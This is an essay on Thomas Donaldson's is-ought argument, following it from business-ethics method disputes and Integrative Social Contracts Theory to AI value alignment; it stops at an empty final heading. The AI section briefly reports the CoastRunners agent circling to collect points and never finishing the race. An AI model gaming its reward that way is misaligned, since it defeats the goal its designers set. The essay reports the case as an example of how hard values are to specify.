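# Thomas Donaldson's is-ought argument, from business ethics to AI value alignment

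## Why Donaldson held that facts about business cannot settle what business ought to do

Thomas Donaldson's is-ought argument is that facts about how people behave cannot by themselves show how people ought to behave. The argument bears on whether a researcher who studies managers, or a machine trained on records of human conduct, can learn what is right by observing what people do. Donaldson first made it in the early 1990s, in a dispute about research methods in business ethics, and returned to it about twenty-five years later in joint papers on artificial intelligence with Tae Wan Kim and John Hooker.

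Donaldson is a philosopher who worked mostly in business schools. Wharton's profile page, *Thomas Donaldson*, lists posts at Loyola University of Chicago, the University of Virginia and Georgetown before a chair at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, where Donaldson is now professor emeritus. Donaldson also co-founded the Society for Business Ethics, and so helped build the field whose methods were in dispute.

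### Hume's gap and Moore's fallacy

A descriptive statement is about how things are, such as that most suppliers in some trade pay bribes. A normative statement is about what someone ought to do, or about what is good or bad, such as that suppliers ought not to pay bribes. Even if every supplier in the trade paid bribes, that would not make the normative statement false, because it isn't a prediction about what suppliers will do.

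In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that moralists reason for some time about God or human affairs in sentences built on "is", then pass without comment to sentences built on "ought". He observed that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that a writer should explain how it could follow from relations so different from it. Philosophers have mostly read the passage as stating the is-ought gap, the logical claim that no normative conclusion follows from descriptive premises alone.

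*The Reconciliation Project* (Alzola, 2011), a critical review of the dispute that Donaldson joined, uses insider trading as an example. Suppose a survey showed that investors almost always stop trusting a stock market once insider trading becomes common there. The finding would not show that insider trading is wrong without a premise such as "traders ought not to undermine confidence in the market". A normative premise that links facts to a normative conclusion is called a bridge premise. It makes the argument valid, but it needs its own defense, which more surveys will not provide.

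G. E. Moore's naturalistic fallacy is a mistake about definition. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argued that "good" names a simple property that nobody can define, and that philosophers who equated it with pleasure, or with whatever evolution favors, committed this fallacy. To test a definition, he granted that a thing has the proposed property and then asked whether it is good. We can sensibly ask "This is pleasant, but is it good?" but not "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" Moore concluded that "good" and "pleasant" cannot mean the same thing.

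Someone can commit either error without the other. A hedonist who defines "good" as "pleasant" can validly infer "this is good" from "this is pleasant", but Moore objects to the definition. A manager who concludes from an industry survey that a practice must be acceptable has probably never defined "good". Moore's argument is also the more contested of the two. William Frankena objected in 1939 that calling such a definition a fallacy assumes what Moore had to prove, and later philosophers pointed out that water is H₂O even though competent speakers could once sensibly ask whether it was.

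Donaldson's later papers use Moore's term "naturalistic fallacy" for the error Hume identified. The abstract of a 2021 paper with Kim and Hooker, which Wharton reproduces, defines the fallacy as an attempt to derive "ought" from "is". This usually does no harm, because Donaldson's argument needs only Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought", and a reader who thinks Moore was wrong about "good" can still accept it. But it matters against a naturalist who defines "good" in terms of some fact and so already has a way to get from "is" to "ought". To answer that naturalist, Donaldson would need Moore's disputed argument as well as Hume's.

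### The dispute over integration

By the early 1990s, two groups of scholars called their work business ethics. Philosophers applied ethical theory to what managers and firms should do, while social scientists in business schools studied what managers did and why. Treviño and Weaver's *Business ETHICS/BUSINESS ethics* (1994), already circulating in 1991, compared the two groups under five headings: academic home, language, underlying assumptions, the purpose and scope of theory, and the criteria for judging a theory.

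Philosophers and empirical researchers differed so much that they could misunderstand each other's titles. As Alzola explains, a philosopher who calls a decision "ethical" is usually praising it, while an empirical researcher means that it bears on what people regard as moral matters, even if the decision is disgraceful. Philosophers also assume that people act autonomously, whereas empirical researchers tend to look for outside causes of what people do. Empirical researchers judge a theory by how well it predicts and explains behavior, while philosophers seek reflective equilibrium, in which general principles and considered judgments about cases have been revised in light of each other until they fit together.

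Near the end of their paper, Linda Treviño and Gary Weaver asked whether the two inquiries could be integrated. Their companion piece, *Normative And Empirical Business Ethics* (1994), sets out three possible answers. Parallelism keeps the inquiries apart, for both practical and conceptual reasons. Under symbiosis, each inquiry draws on the other in choosing what to study or in applying its results, but their concepts and methods stay distinct. For example, a philosopher might take up a problem that a survey of managers has revealed. Theoretical integration alters or combines the theories themselves, along with their methods and basic assumptions. Its most ambitious form, which Alzola reports under the name "theoretical unity", rests on the view that the two inquiries were never separate, because no description of human activity is normatively neutral.

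Donaldson answered first in a 1992 conference paper, "On Resisting Temptation", and then in *When Integration Fails* (1994), which appeared in the same issue of *Business Ethics Quarterly* as the papers by Treviño and Weaver. He called their question "haunting" and began by describing how differently the two camps see the world. In his account, the natural scientist believes that anyone with good enough techniques can discover reality, and that values are no part of it. The traditional moral philosopher, he wrote, believes that most important issues belong to ethics, that empirical work is often trivial and always needs ethical guidance, and that scientists' theories contain normative assumptions the scientists fail to recognize. Donaldson noted that the two camps were suspicious of each other.

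Donaldson held that attempting full integration is like attempting to combine triangularity and circularity, a comparison Alzola quotes with approval. Anyone can draw a triangle inside a circle, and an architect can use both shapes in one building, but nobody can draw a single figure that is both. The attempt fails because the condition that makes a figure a triangle excludes the condition that makes it a circle, not because of academic politics or too little effort.

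Alzola explains why the comparison also applies to research. A descriptive theory has to fit what people do, so managers who behave differently than it predicts are evidence against it. Bad behavior by managers does not count against a normative theory, because part of the theory's purpose is to condemn such behavior. If one set of axioms served both purposes, each new fraud would count against the axioms as a failed prediction, yet scholars would need the same axioms to condemn the fraud. Alzola concludes that scholars cannot describe causes and evaluate conduct from the same premises, and calls it a category mistake to judge an ethical theory by its predictive power.

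This reasoning counts against theoretical unity but not against symbiosis. Donaldson said so in *Should Business be Moral?* (2007), a reply to the German business scholar Hans-Ulrich Küpper. Küpper wanted business ethics to rely on logic and empirical research because, he argued, people can accept values only personally. Donaldson agreed that empirical work should be more prominent and that the difference between empirical and normative method is "almost irreconcilable". But Küpper had also written that science must respect everybody's freedom to choose their own values. Donaldson pointed out that this is itself a normative claim, and one Küpper plainly meant to apply even to people who would prefer otherwise. A second argument in the reply is weaker. Donaldson cited Karl Popper and observed that the doctrine that only falsifiable propositions can be true is not itself falsifiable, but Popper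 proposed falsifiability as the mark of scientific statements, never as a condition of truth.

Donaldson used the term "normative triangulation" for the cooperation that remains possible. A surveyor can work out a ship's distance from shore without measuring it directly, using two angles and the length of a baseline. On Donaldson's reading, Adam Smith did something comparable in *The Wealth of Nations*. Smith combined a normative precept, that the wealth of nations matters, with a fact, that people in trade act mostly from self-interest. He could then argue that a society has moral reason to give self-interest room, since everyone, including the poorest, would gain from the surplus. This inference is consistent with Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" because one of its premises is already normative.

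### Three ways of rejecting the division

In *Business Ethics* (1994), published in the same journal issue, Bart Victor and Carroll Stephens took the opposite side and called for a synthesis of normative philosophy and social science. They warned that scholars who ignore how people actually behave risk "unreal philosophy", and that those who ignore norms risk "amoral social science". Donaldson can accept both warnings. Someone ignorant of psychology can still reason validly, and symbiosis between normative and empirical work would remedy the ignorance. But Victor and Stephens also described business ethics as a single field in which fact-value distinctions are inappropriate. Their warnings do not support that claim, because the need for two kinds of knowledge is not evidence that they are one kind.

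William Frederick, a management scholar at the University of Pittsburgh, tried to ground business values in biology and physics. In "Anchoring Values in Nature", his 1991 presidential address to the Society for Business Ethics, which Donaldson cites, he traced the main business values to natural processes. The chief value was economizing, the thrifty use of resources that lets living things hold off disorder and decay. Another was the drive to accumulate power. Frederick later also drew on neuroscience and evolutionary psychology, and Alzola counts the result as a case of full integration.

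Hume's gap is easiest to see in Frederick's account of economizing. Even if Frederick was right about where economizing comes from, its natural origin alone cannot make it worth having, because the drive for power has natural roots too. Frederick could reply that economizing sustains life and that life is worth sustaining. That is reasonable to believe, but the claim that life is worth sustaining is a bridge premise from fact to value. Frederick could instead say that "good" just means "life-sustaining". The argument would then concern Moore's objection to defining "good" in natural terms, rather than Hume's gap, and would be much harder to settle.

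R. Edward Freeman, best known for the theory that firms owe consideration to all their stakeholders, raised a different objection with Jared Harris. Donaldson relied on sorting statements into facts and values, and they denied that anyone can do this. Freeman had long opposed what he called the separation thesis, the idea that a business decision has no moral content and a moral decision has no business content. In *The Impossibility of the Separation Thesis*, Harris and Freeman (2008) traced that idea to the division between facts and values and rejected both. They asked, for example, whether a firm that gives someone a job has provided economic value or moral value.

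They drew on W. V. O. Quine's view that we cannot test statements about the world against experience one at a time. They took from Hilary Putnam the example of "cruel", a word that both describes and condemns conduct. They also adopted John Searle's diagnosis that a rigid split between "is" and "ought" "rests on a certain picture of the way words relate to the world", one that omits commitment, responsibility and obligation.

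Searle had gone further in the same 1964 article by offering a derivation. Jones tells Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars," and in saying this makes a promise. To promise is to place oneself under an obligation, and a person under an obligation ought, other things being equal, to do what it requires. So Jones ought to pay. The usual reply is that the step from promise to obligation has two readings. It can be read as a report of the rules of promising, like a report that bishops move diagonally, in which case the conclusion also only reports what the rules require. Or it can be read as committing the speaker to those rules, in which case it is a normative premise. A promise to pay a bribe illustrates the difference, because the rules of promising cover it like any other promise, yet few people would conclude that Jones ought to pay.

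The claim that facts and values are entangled is harder to dismiss. In 1928 the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published tests of honesty on more than 8,000 schoolchildren. They recorded, among other things, whether a child pocketed change left in an empty classroom and whether a child lied to keep another out of trouble. Alzola objects to both measures, because a child may sincerely believe in finders keepers and a lie told for a friend may show loyalty. So the researchers had to decide what counts as honesty before they could measure it, and that decision was open to moral criticism. If much of social science is like this, many of the "facts" in business research already contain values.

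Donaldson's logical claim survives, because the premise that a manager was cruel is not purely descriptive, and so an "ought" drawn from it is not derived from description alone. But the claim becomes less useful, because a rule against deriving norms from pure description gives little guidance to scholars who seldom have any, and Hume's gap cannot be used to show that they have it. Alzola replies that words such as "right" and "wrong" remain primarily evaluative however many words like "cruel" there are, and that the entanglement of fact and value discredits complete separation without establishing complete integration. This seems correct, since Harris and Freeman themselves allow that a researcher may sometimes keep the ethical part of a story in the background, which would be hard to do if nobody could distinguish it from the rest.

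They also argue that scholars who present profit maximization as a neutral assumption teach managers to maximize profit, and so spread values while appearing to hold none. This may well be true, and it is a reason to watch how people use the distinction between facts and values, but it doesn't show that the distinction is false.

### Corporate governance and the reverse error

Donaldson also targeted concealed values in a later article on theories of how corporations should be run. In *The Epistemic Fault Line in Corporate Governance*, Donaldson (2012) argued that a fault line between positive (descriptive) and normative concepts lies beneath these theories. He presented what he called an impossibility theorem for corporate governance, meant to show that contemporary theories neglect normative concepts. Part of his aim was to help scholars make their normative assumptions clear, so that they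 could use existing models better and design more sophisticated ones.

Agency theory studies how owners can get managers to act in the owners' interest. An agency theorist might establish that stock options bring managers' decisions closer to what shareholders want, but no amount of data on option grants can settle whether managers ought to put shareholders first. In his reply to Küpper, Donaldson had called this question indispensable to business ethics and noted that economists who distrust business ethics answer it all the time. Milton Friedman, for example, ruled out fraud and deception in the pursuit of profit, and conservative economists insist that managers who take lavish perks violate a moral duty to the owners.

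Donaldson, Harris and Freeman all hold that supposedly neutral theories of the firm carry values that their authors have not defended. They disagree about what to do next. Donaldson wants scholars to state the normative premise separately and argue for it, while Harris and Freeman doubt that anyone can separate it from the narrative around it. Harris and Freeman's own criticism favors Donaldson here, because a critic who complains that the doctrine of profit maximization conceals a particular set of values must be able to say which values those are.

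A year later Donaldson turned to the opposite mistake. *Positive Economics and the Normativistic Fallacy* (Schreck, van Aaken and Donaldson, 2013) uses the term "normativistic fallacy" for drawing practical conclusions from values without facts. It presents practical reasoning about corporate responsibility as a syllogism, with one normative premise, one empirical premise and a conclusion about what to do. For example, the directors of a clothing company may rightly believe that it ought to improve the lives of children who work for its suppliers, but it does not follow that the company should drop those suppliers. Doing so would make the children's lives worse if they would then move to more dangerous work, and judging whether they would requires knowledge of the local labor market.

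Facts also bear on what people ought to do through the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what is impossible for them. Psychologists have argued that well-meaning people regularly make choices that conflict with their own ethical beliefs, because of limits in how they think. If those limits are pervasive, and people ought to do only what they can, then perhaps the principles that business ethicists recommend have no practical relevance. Kim, Monge and Strudler (2015) called this the Radical Behavioral Challenge and set out to answer it in *Bounded Ethicality and The Principle That "Ought" Implies "Can"*. Hume's gap is no defense against the challenge, which combines psychological findings with a principle about obligation. A philosopher who wants to resist it has to show that people can do better than the psychologists suppose, or that "can" means something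 less demanding.

Both fallacies involve leaving out a premise. The clothing company is missing a factual one, and can send someone to find out what happens to the children. A person who reasons from facts alone is missing a moral premise, which fieldwork cannot provide. Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee had proposed to get it from a hypothetical social contract.

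## How social contracts and practical reasoning were meant to join facts to norms

Donaldson worked out the contract with Thomas Dunfee, a legal scholar at Wharton, in a 1994 article and then in the book *Ties That Bind* (1999). Their Integrative Social Contracts Theory, or ISCT, keeps factual and moral questions separate but gives each a place in one procedure. Despite its name, the theory doesn't attempt the full integration that Donaldson also rejected in 1994. Donaldson and Dunfee set out to explain which facts a manager needs to judge a practice, and which moral premise to combine them with.

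Donaldson and Dunfee (2000), in *Precis for Ties that Bind*, describe two kinds of "contracts". The first kind consists of implicit understandings that bind companies, industries and economic systems into moral communities. These understandings exist, so researchers can study them. The second kind is a deeper, universal contract, which is a thought experiment and takes precedence over the first.

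### The two contracts

Donaldson and Dunfee call the universal agreement the macrosocial contract. They imagine everyone who takes part in economic life meeting to agree on the ground rules of business ethics. The participants do not know how rich they are or which firms and trades they belong to, so nobody can bargain for rules that favor their position. But they keep their basic moral convictions, unlike the parties to John Rawls's imagined contract in *A Theory of Justice*, who do not even know their idea of a good life.

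Donaldson and Dunfee argue that such people would not try to write a complete code. General moral theories are too abstract to settle, for every trade, when a gift to a client becomes improper, nobody can gather all the relevant facts, and business practices keep changing. Donaldson and Dunfee call this predicament bounded moral rationality. The contractors also want to be free to join economic communities whose rules suit them. They would therefore leave each community some "moral free space" to make its own rules.

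A community makes those rules through microsocial contracts, an idea that grew out of Dunfee's earlier work on existing social contracts in smaller groups. *Community, business ethics, and global capitalism* quotes the definition of these contracts as "agreements or shared understandings about the moral norms relevant to specific economic interactions". Communities may differ on some matters, and one of Donaldson and Dunfee's examples is how strictly people should keep to appointment times.

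The contractors would attach conditions to this freedom. A local norm counts only if it is authentic, meaning that a substantial majority of the community think the behavior right (or wrong) and a substantial majority act accordingly. Members must also consent to the norm, and their consent means little unless they can speak against it (voice) and leave the community (exit). The norm still binds nobody if it conflicts with a hypernorm, a basic moral principle for judging every community's norms. Donaldson and Dunfee needed this limit because they recognized that a company could have an authentic norm in favor of discrimination. They also wrote six priority rules for conflicts between norms that meet all the conditions.

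The definition of an authentic norm covers attitudes as well as behavior, but researchers often fail to distinguish the two. In *When Are Norms Prescriptive?*, Scharding and Warren reviewed research on ethical norms and found that imprecise language often makes it unclear whether a "norm" prescribes conduct or merely describes it. Most of the studies, they argue, show only that people copy what others do or think. A salesperson who pays bribes because colleagues do may still think it wrong, and if most of the sales force agree, the firm has a habit of bribery but no authentic norm that permits it.

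### Bribery, step by step

Donaldson and Dunfee discuss bribery at length. Suppose a local agent tells a foreign construction company that everyone who wins road contracts in the country pays the minister, and that this is just the custom.

Whether the custom is an authentic norm is mostly an empirical question about how many people pay and how many approve. Donaldson and Dunfee doubt that bribery would often qualify, because countries outlaw bribing their own officials even where it is common. They add that an official who takes a bribe usually breaks an existing understanding with the government as employer. But the company must also decide which community to ask. Contractors and ministers may approve of the payments while taxpayers do not, and a survey cannot determine whose approval matters.

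The company then has to learn whether a contractor can refuse to pay and still bid, and whether a civil servant can complain without losing their job. These are facts about voice and exit. The macrosocial contract supplies the moral claim that a norm lacks authority without voice and exit.

The next step is the comparison with hypernorms. As Nichols (2021) notes, Donaldson and Dunfee suggest that corruption usually violates a hypernorm granting "a universal right to political participation". If citizens have a right to influence how their government spends money, a minister who sells a spending decision takes away some of that influence. The claim that citizens have this right is normative, while whether a given payment interferes with it is an empirical question. Paying a clerk a few dollars to stamp a form that the clerk had to stamp anyway might interfere very little. This fits "When Ethics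 Travel" (1999), where Donaldson and Dunfee say only that bribery "generally" violates hypernorms.

The minister's bribe is already ruled out, so the company does not need the priority rules. It would need them if officials and contractors in the host country approved of modest holiday gifts while an equally authentic norm in its home country forbade such gifts. One rule gives priority to the host community's norm when a transaction takes place solely within that community and does no significant harm to outsiders. Others give priority to the norm of the larger community, the more precise norm, or the norm that the economic environment depends on. Who receives the gifts and who loses by them are facts, but it is a moral judgment that these facts should decide which norm takes priority. The rules can also conflict, and the company then has to weigh them.

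### How an observed norm can bind

Researchers discover authentic norms by observation, yet Donaldson and Dunfee hold that people ought to obey them. This looks like the inference that Donaldson called a fallacy. The macrosocial contract supplies the missing premise that members of an economic community ought to follow its authentic norms when those norms are compatible with hypernorms. Suppose the engineers at a firm have an authentic norm of crediting junior colleagues for their ideas, and no hypernorm forbids it. Together with the premise, these two claims entail that the engineers ought to give that credit.

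Donaldson and Dunfee defend the premise by claiming that the contractors would agree to it, but nobody actually did. John Kultgen raised this difficulty in 1986 against Donaldson's earlier social contract for corporations, suggesting that without real agreement the contract might be only a "minor heuristic exercise". Nien-hê Hsieh returned to the objection in a 2015 article on social contracts and corporate purpose. The objection is serious because hypothetical consent does not usually bind anybody. For example, a tenant who would have accepted a higher rent does not owe the difference.

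Donaldson replied that the contract clarifies obligations rather than creating them. This answers the objection about the tenant, because the contractors' agreement is no longer the source of anyone's obligations, only a way to work out what people already owe each other. But the contract then adds no authority of its own, and the normative premise is only as good as the contractors' reasons for accepting it. Those reasons include the value of letting communities govern themselves and the unfairness of rigged rules. Someone who rejects them has no reason to care what the contractors would agree to.

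Microsocial contracts more plausibly count as real agreements, though the consent is usually tacit. Hume attacked tacit consent in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He wrote that saying a poor peasant consents to a government by staying in the country is like saying a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority, although he can leave only by jumping into the sea. The rights of voice and exit are meant to exclude such cases. But they leave open the moral question of how hard leaving can become before staying no longer counts as consent, for example for a worker in a town with one employer.

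Even open consent creates an obligation only if we also assume that consent binds, as critics said of the promise in Searle's example. ISCT includes that assumption among the terms of the macrosocial contract, so even its most empirical part depends on a moral claim that does not come from observation.

### The dispute over hypernorms

Hypernorms are the theory's main protection against authentic norms that are cruel or unjust. Donaldson and Dunfee wrote that the contractors "bring with them" the deep moral values that the book calls hypernorms, so hypernorms cannot get their authority from the macrosocial contract. The two authors did not commit to another source either, and in 1994 they declined to decide whether hypernorms rest on reason alone, as Kant would have held, or partly on history, as Hegel would.

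They offered a way of recognizing hypernorms instead. *Ties That Bind* lists eleven kinds of evidence, and if at least two support a principle, managers should presume it is a hypernorm until someone shows otherwise. The evidence can be widespread consensus that the principle is universal, its inclusion in well-known global industry standards, or regular references to it in the international media as a global ethical standard. It can also be support from nongovernmental organizations, regional bodies of governments, global business organizations, an international profession or the laws of many countries. Agreement with the major religions, the major philosophies or research on universal human values also counts.

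Almost all of these are facts about what people believe or what institutions endorse. If agreement makes a principle a hypernorm, then a hypernorm is only the authentic norm of a very large community, and ISCT derives an "ought" from an "is" where it most needs an independent standard. There is no fallacy if agreement is merely a sign that a principle is sound.

The recent history of bribery shows why the choice matters. In the mid-1990s few countries besides the United States punished their companies for bribing foreign officials, and Germany still let companies deduct the bribes from their taxes. In 1997 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, adopted a convention against such bribery, and national laws followed. If agreement creates a hypernorm, bribing foreign officials may have begun to violate one only around then. If agreement is instead evidence of a hypernorm, the practice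 could have been wrong all along, and the reformers who condemned the laws that allowed it in 1990 could have been right.

Agreement can mislead even when it is treated only as evidence. The United States pressed other governments to adopt the convention, partly because its own companies were losing business, so the laws of thirty countries did not reflect thirty independent judgments. A single campaign can produce laws, industry codes and favorable press coverage, which are three items on the list. For much of history, the laws of many countries permitted slavery and religious authorities defended it. A manager applying the list then could easily have found two kinds of evidence for a principle that allowed slavery.

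Andreas Scherer, a management scholar at the University of Zurich, and Guido Palazzo argued in 2007 that the reasoning behind hypernorms was "monological", meaning that a theorist thinks through an imaginary contract alone and announces the result to everyone else. In "Can Hypernorms Be Justified?" (2015), Scherer held that Donaldson and Dunfee had neglected the procedure by which people identify and justify norms. He proposed one based on the discourse ethics of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which holds that a norm is valid if the people it affects could all accept it in an honest discussion that is open to everyone, with equal rights and without coercion.

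In a 2017 reply, Donaldson conceded that he and Dunfee had said little about stakeholder participation, and that the best procedures for finding principles in business would resemble the discussion Habermas described. He defended the eleven kinds of evidence as a practical aid but admitted that the book's ambiguity had caused confusion. He also reported that Dunfee had been more inclined than he was to base morals on existing patterns of belief.

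Some of the ambiguity arises because Donaldson and Dunfee, who wrote the list, did not fully agree about what makes a moral principle sound. To be consistent with his 1994 argument, Donaldson has to treat the list as evidence. Dunfee's inclination would derive an "ought" from an "is", which Hume objected to, unless he adds the premise that people ought to follow whatever moral beliefs are widespread. The history of slavery is a strong reason to reject that premise.

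Scherer's procedure needs a normative premise as well. An actual consensus is itself a fact, and it has authority only if the discussion met the moral requirements of being honest, equal and free. Habermas argued that anyone who argues seriously has already accepted these requirements, so nobody can argue against them without self-contradiction. If he was right, the premise is unusually secure. But accepting rules during an argument might not bind a person to them afterwards.

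Freeman and Harris (2009), in *Creating Ties That Bind*, made a related but more sympathetic criticism. A year after rejecting the division between facts and values, they praised ISCT as an example of how to integrate normative and descriptive business ethics. But they thought it lacked an account of how microsocial contracts connect to hypernorms. The gap is real, since some principles began as local norms. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, drew on moral traditions from several parts of the world. ISCT still needs an account of how such norms became hypernorms, if not by spreading widely.

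### Reasons that end in intrinsic values

Donaldson (2021), in *How Values Ground Value Creation*, gave a second account of how facts and norms work together, this time without a contract. He calls it the practical inference framework. Practical inference is reasoning that ends in an action, as when a thirsty person reaches for water. Its simplest form is the syllogism that Donaldson had already used with Schreck and van Aaken, and his first example concerns hiring:

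1. Organization ABC values fairness.
2. Creating diverse hiring pools is the most efficient means to achieve fairness.
3. Therefore, ABC creates diverse hiring pools.

Donaldson labels the first line a value premise, but as worded it states a fact about ABC. The same form would fit a company that values family connections, finds that recruiting employees' relatives is the most efficient way to preserve those connections, and recruits relatives. The reasoning explains what the company does without justifying it. To justify ABC's hiring policy, the premise has to be that ABC ought to be fair, or that fairness is worth pursuing. Donaldson words another example this way, starting from the premise that firms ought to minimize transaction costs, the costs of making and enforcing deals.

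That premise is normative, but one can still ask why firms ought to do so. Donaldson holds that the chain of answers must end in an intrinsic value, one whose worth does not depend on any further value. He imagines a woman whose friend asks why she is applying for a job. She wants a salary so that she can contribute to her family. When the friend asks why she values that, she tells him to stop, because contributing to one's family is worth doing for its own sake.

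Donaldson's longest example is a local hospital that plans to join a multihospital system. The merger would remove duplicated work and cut administrative costs, which would increase shareholder value. But Donaldson calls shareholder value an orphan until the hospital can connect it to something of intrinsic worth, such as its duties to its owners or people's health. Facts about costs and staffing are at the bottom of this chain of reasons and show whether the merger would save money.

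A justification must reach an intrinsic value, and the action must also be compatible with any others at stake. If the savings required layoffs that unfairly discriminated against minorities, the justification would fail even if shareholders and patients both gained. Intrinsic values can also conflict with each other, as when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had to decide whether to fire James Damore, an engineer whose memo attributed the shortage of women in senior posts partly to differences in ability between the sexes. On Donaldson's account, Pichai had to reconcile free expression with an inclusive workplace. Donaldson leaves such conflicts to broad moral theories, such as utilitarianism. He now uses social contract theory more narrowly, to connect business goals such as profit to intrinsic values.

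The framework makes it harder to hide a moral premise, since anyone who defends a merger by its savings has to say what the savings are for. It is less useful for showing which values are intrinsic. The woman's answer shows where her reasons stop, so Donaldson writes that the value is intrinsic "at least for her". A miser's reasons might stop at the salary. Donaldson clearly means more than this, and he refuses to reduce intrinsic values to desires or preferences. He quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor, who observes that when some higher good moves us, we sense that we are responding to what is good in it. But Taylor is describing how valuing feels, and a fanatic may have the same feeling.

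Donaldson also leaves open which values belong on the list. He finds a "remarkable overlapping consensus" among the lists drawn up by philosophers, psychologists and the United Nations, and expects the discussion of them never to end. He calls intrinsic values "hypernorms" too, because people use them to judge lower norms. The dispute with Scherer therefore applies to these values, since overlap among lists is again a fact about agreement.

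Kim and Donaldson's *Rethinking Right* (2018) contains the fullest answer. They wrote it for management researchers who study values but assume that no value can be objectively better than another. Kim and Donaldson ask these researchers to accept a limited form of moral objectivity, in which they look for reasons that actually support a moral claim, regardless of who believes it. They do not defend one theory of what makes moral claims true. They note that some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, think moral claims can be objectively true even if no object in the world makes them true. On this view, nobody has to derive an "ought" from a natural fact.

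Kim and Donaldson describe reflective equilibrium, a widely accepted account of how to justify moral claims, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. Someone may believe that any wage a worker accepts is fair, and also judge that an employer wrongs a desperate migrant by paying a tenth of the usual rate. One of these beliefs has to change, and background theories about coercion or the purpose of markets help to decide which. If rational and informed people end up agreeing, Kim and Donaldson treat their agreement as an important proxy for objectivity, but they add, following Rawls, that convergence is not itself objectivity. Donaldson needs to read the eleven kinds of evidence this way. This reading is stricter than the book's, because a law or a newspaper's opinion then counts only to the extent that it reflects informed reasoning.

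Kim and Donaldson also answer the skeptic who points to moral disagreement. They note that rational people disagree about empirical matters too, and nobody concludes that there are no facts. They also argue, less convincingly, that the skeptic assumes moral objectivity by presenting the criticism as objectively true. A skeptic can consistently hold, as an objective truth about morality, that no moral claim is objective.

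A more troubling objection to reflective equilibrium is that it starts from judgments people already hold, which may be prejudices. A person raised among slaveholders might adjust principles and judgments until they formed a consistent defense of slavery. Defenders of the method reply that such a person must also consider the arguments of abolitionists and the facts about the people enslaved, and must be willing to give up any belief that does not hold up. This cannot guarantee that everyone will reach the truth, but it does mean that existing moral beliefs must be tested and are not accepted just because people hold them.

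## The objection to learning AI values from human behavior, and the replies to it

Reflective equilibrium requires people to test the moral beliefs they already hold. A machine that learns its values by observing people could absorb beliefs and habits that nobody has tested. Kim and Donaldson addressed this problem in two papers with John Hooker, Kim's colleague at Carnegie Mellon University. The papers are about value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values or sound ethical principles. The three argued that a machine cannot learn what it ought to do from observed behavior alone.

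### Why researchers turned to behavior

Values are hard to write down. The DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives the example of an AI agent trained to get a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It went around in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Philosophers also have no agreed theory for programmers to use. Gabriel thinks that even someone who found the true moral theory would probably fail to persuade everyone else, and that building it into powerful machines would impose one group's values on the rest.

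Human behavior, by contrast, is plentiful, and it contains information about priorities that people would struggle to state. Someone who pays extra for a quiet hotel room has shown roughly what quiet is worth to them. Economists have inferred preferences this way for decades.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the idea to machines. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action, and the machine learns by trial and error to get a high total. The inverse method infers a reward function from behavior. Suppose a machine has records of a commuter's drives. It tests many reward functions that weigh time, tolls and risk differently, predicts how a person with each set of priorities would drive, and keeps the functions that best predict the recorded routes. It then uses the result to plan, and may find a better route than any the commuter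 took.

To predict the routes, the machine needs an assumption about how well people pursue their goals. A common one is that people are "noisily rational", meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If one route is worth one unit more than another, the commuter is about 2.7 times as likely to take the better one.

The machine doesn't have to drive as the commuter does. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped develop the method, made this point in *Human Compatible* (2019) with the example of an official who demands bribes because his salary won't pay for his children's education. According to Russell, a machine that studied the official would learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, rather than learning to take bribes itself. It could then look for ways to help him that hurt nobody else.

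### The charge of deriving "ought" from "is"

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished two kinds of value alignment. Mimetic alignment copies what people do, prefer or say they value. Anchored alignment ties a machine's behavior to intrinsic values, such as honesty or health, or to ethical principles justified independently of observed behavior. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, apart from familiar exceptions such as lying to a gunman who asks where your spouse is.

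This definition of mimetic alignment includes both a machine that copies the official's bribery and Russell's machine, which only tries to satisfy the official's wishes. Russell's machine avoids the obvious harm, but its designers still have to explain why it ought to give people what they want.

Kim and colleagues based the logical part of their objection on Singer (2015), who wrote in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*: "There are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion." The word "relevantly" is needed because of a puzzle that the logician A. N. Prior published in 1960. The premise that the English commonly drink tea validly implies that either they do so or somebody ought to shoot every New Zealander. This conclusion contains an "ought", but it gives no guidance to anyone who accepts the premise.

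Singer also offered a proof. He represented a statement by all the combinations of facts and moral standards compatible with it. A purely descriptive statement excludes some facts but no moral standard. In a valid argument, every combination compatible with the premises is also compatible with the conclusion. So if the premises are purely descriptive, adding the conclusion to them cannot exclude any moral standard.

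Kim and colleagues expressed their version as Nc ∧ Gc → Np, which means that if a conclusion is normative (Nc) and rests only on the premises (Gc), then at least one premise is normative (Np). They say the rule is violated when someone infers "Not telling the truth is ethical" from "Few people tell the truth." Some kinds of deception may well be ethical, but the number of people who deceive does not show that they are.

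Singer's proof covers only deductive arguments, and machine learning is inductive, since it generalizes from examples to new cases. Magnus and Mandle (2014), in *What kind of is-ought gap is there*, argue that non-deductive reasoning can cross the gap. If someone says we ought to have a picnic because the weather is gorgeous, we can add a premise that good weather is a reason for picnics or accept the inference as it stands. Scientists have a similar choice when they melt one sample of bismuth and draw a conclusion about all bismuth. Magnus and Mandle conclude that enforcing the gap is a practical decision that logic does not settle. *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument* also denies that the gap prevents non-moral beliefs from justifying moral ones.

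This is a good reply to anyone who thinks logic alone rules out learning values from behavior. But the designers must still choose which inferences to allow. "She is in pain and you can easily help, so you ought to" seems a good inference, and "Most people do it, so it is permissible" a bad one. Telling them apart takes a moral judgment, which other people can criticize more easily if the designer states it as a premise.

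### What the cases show

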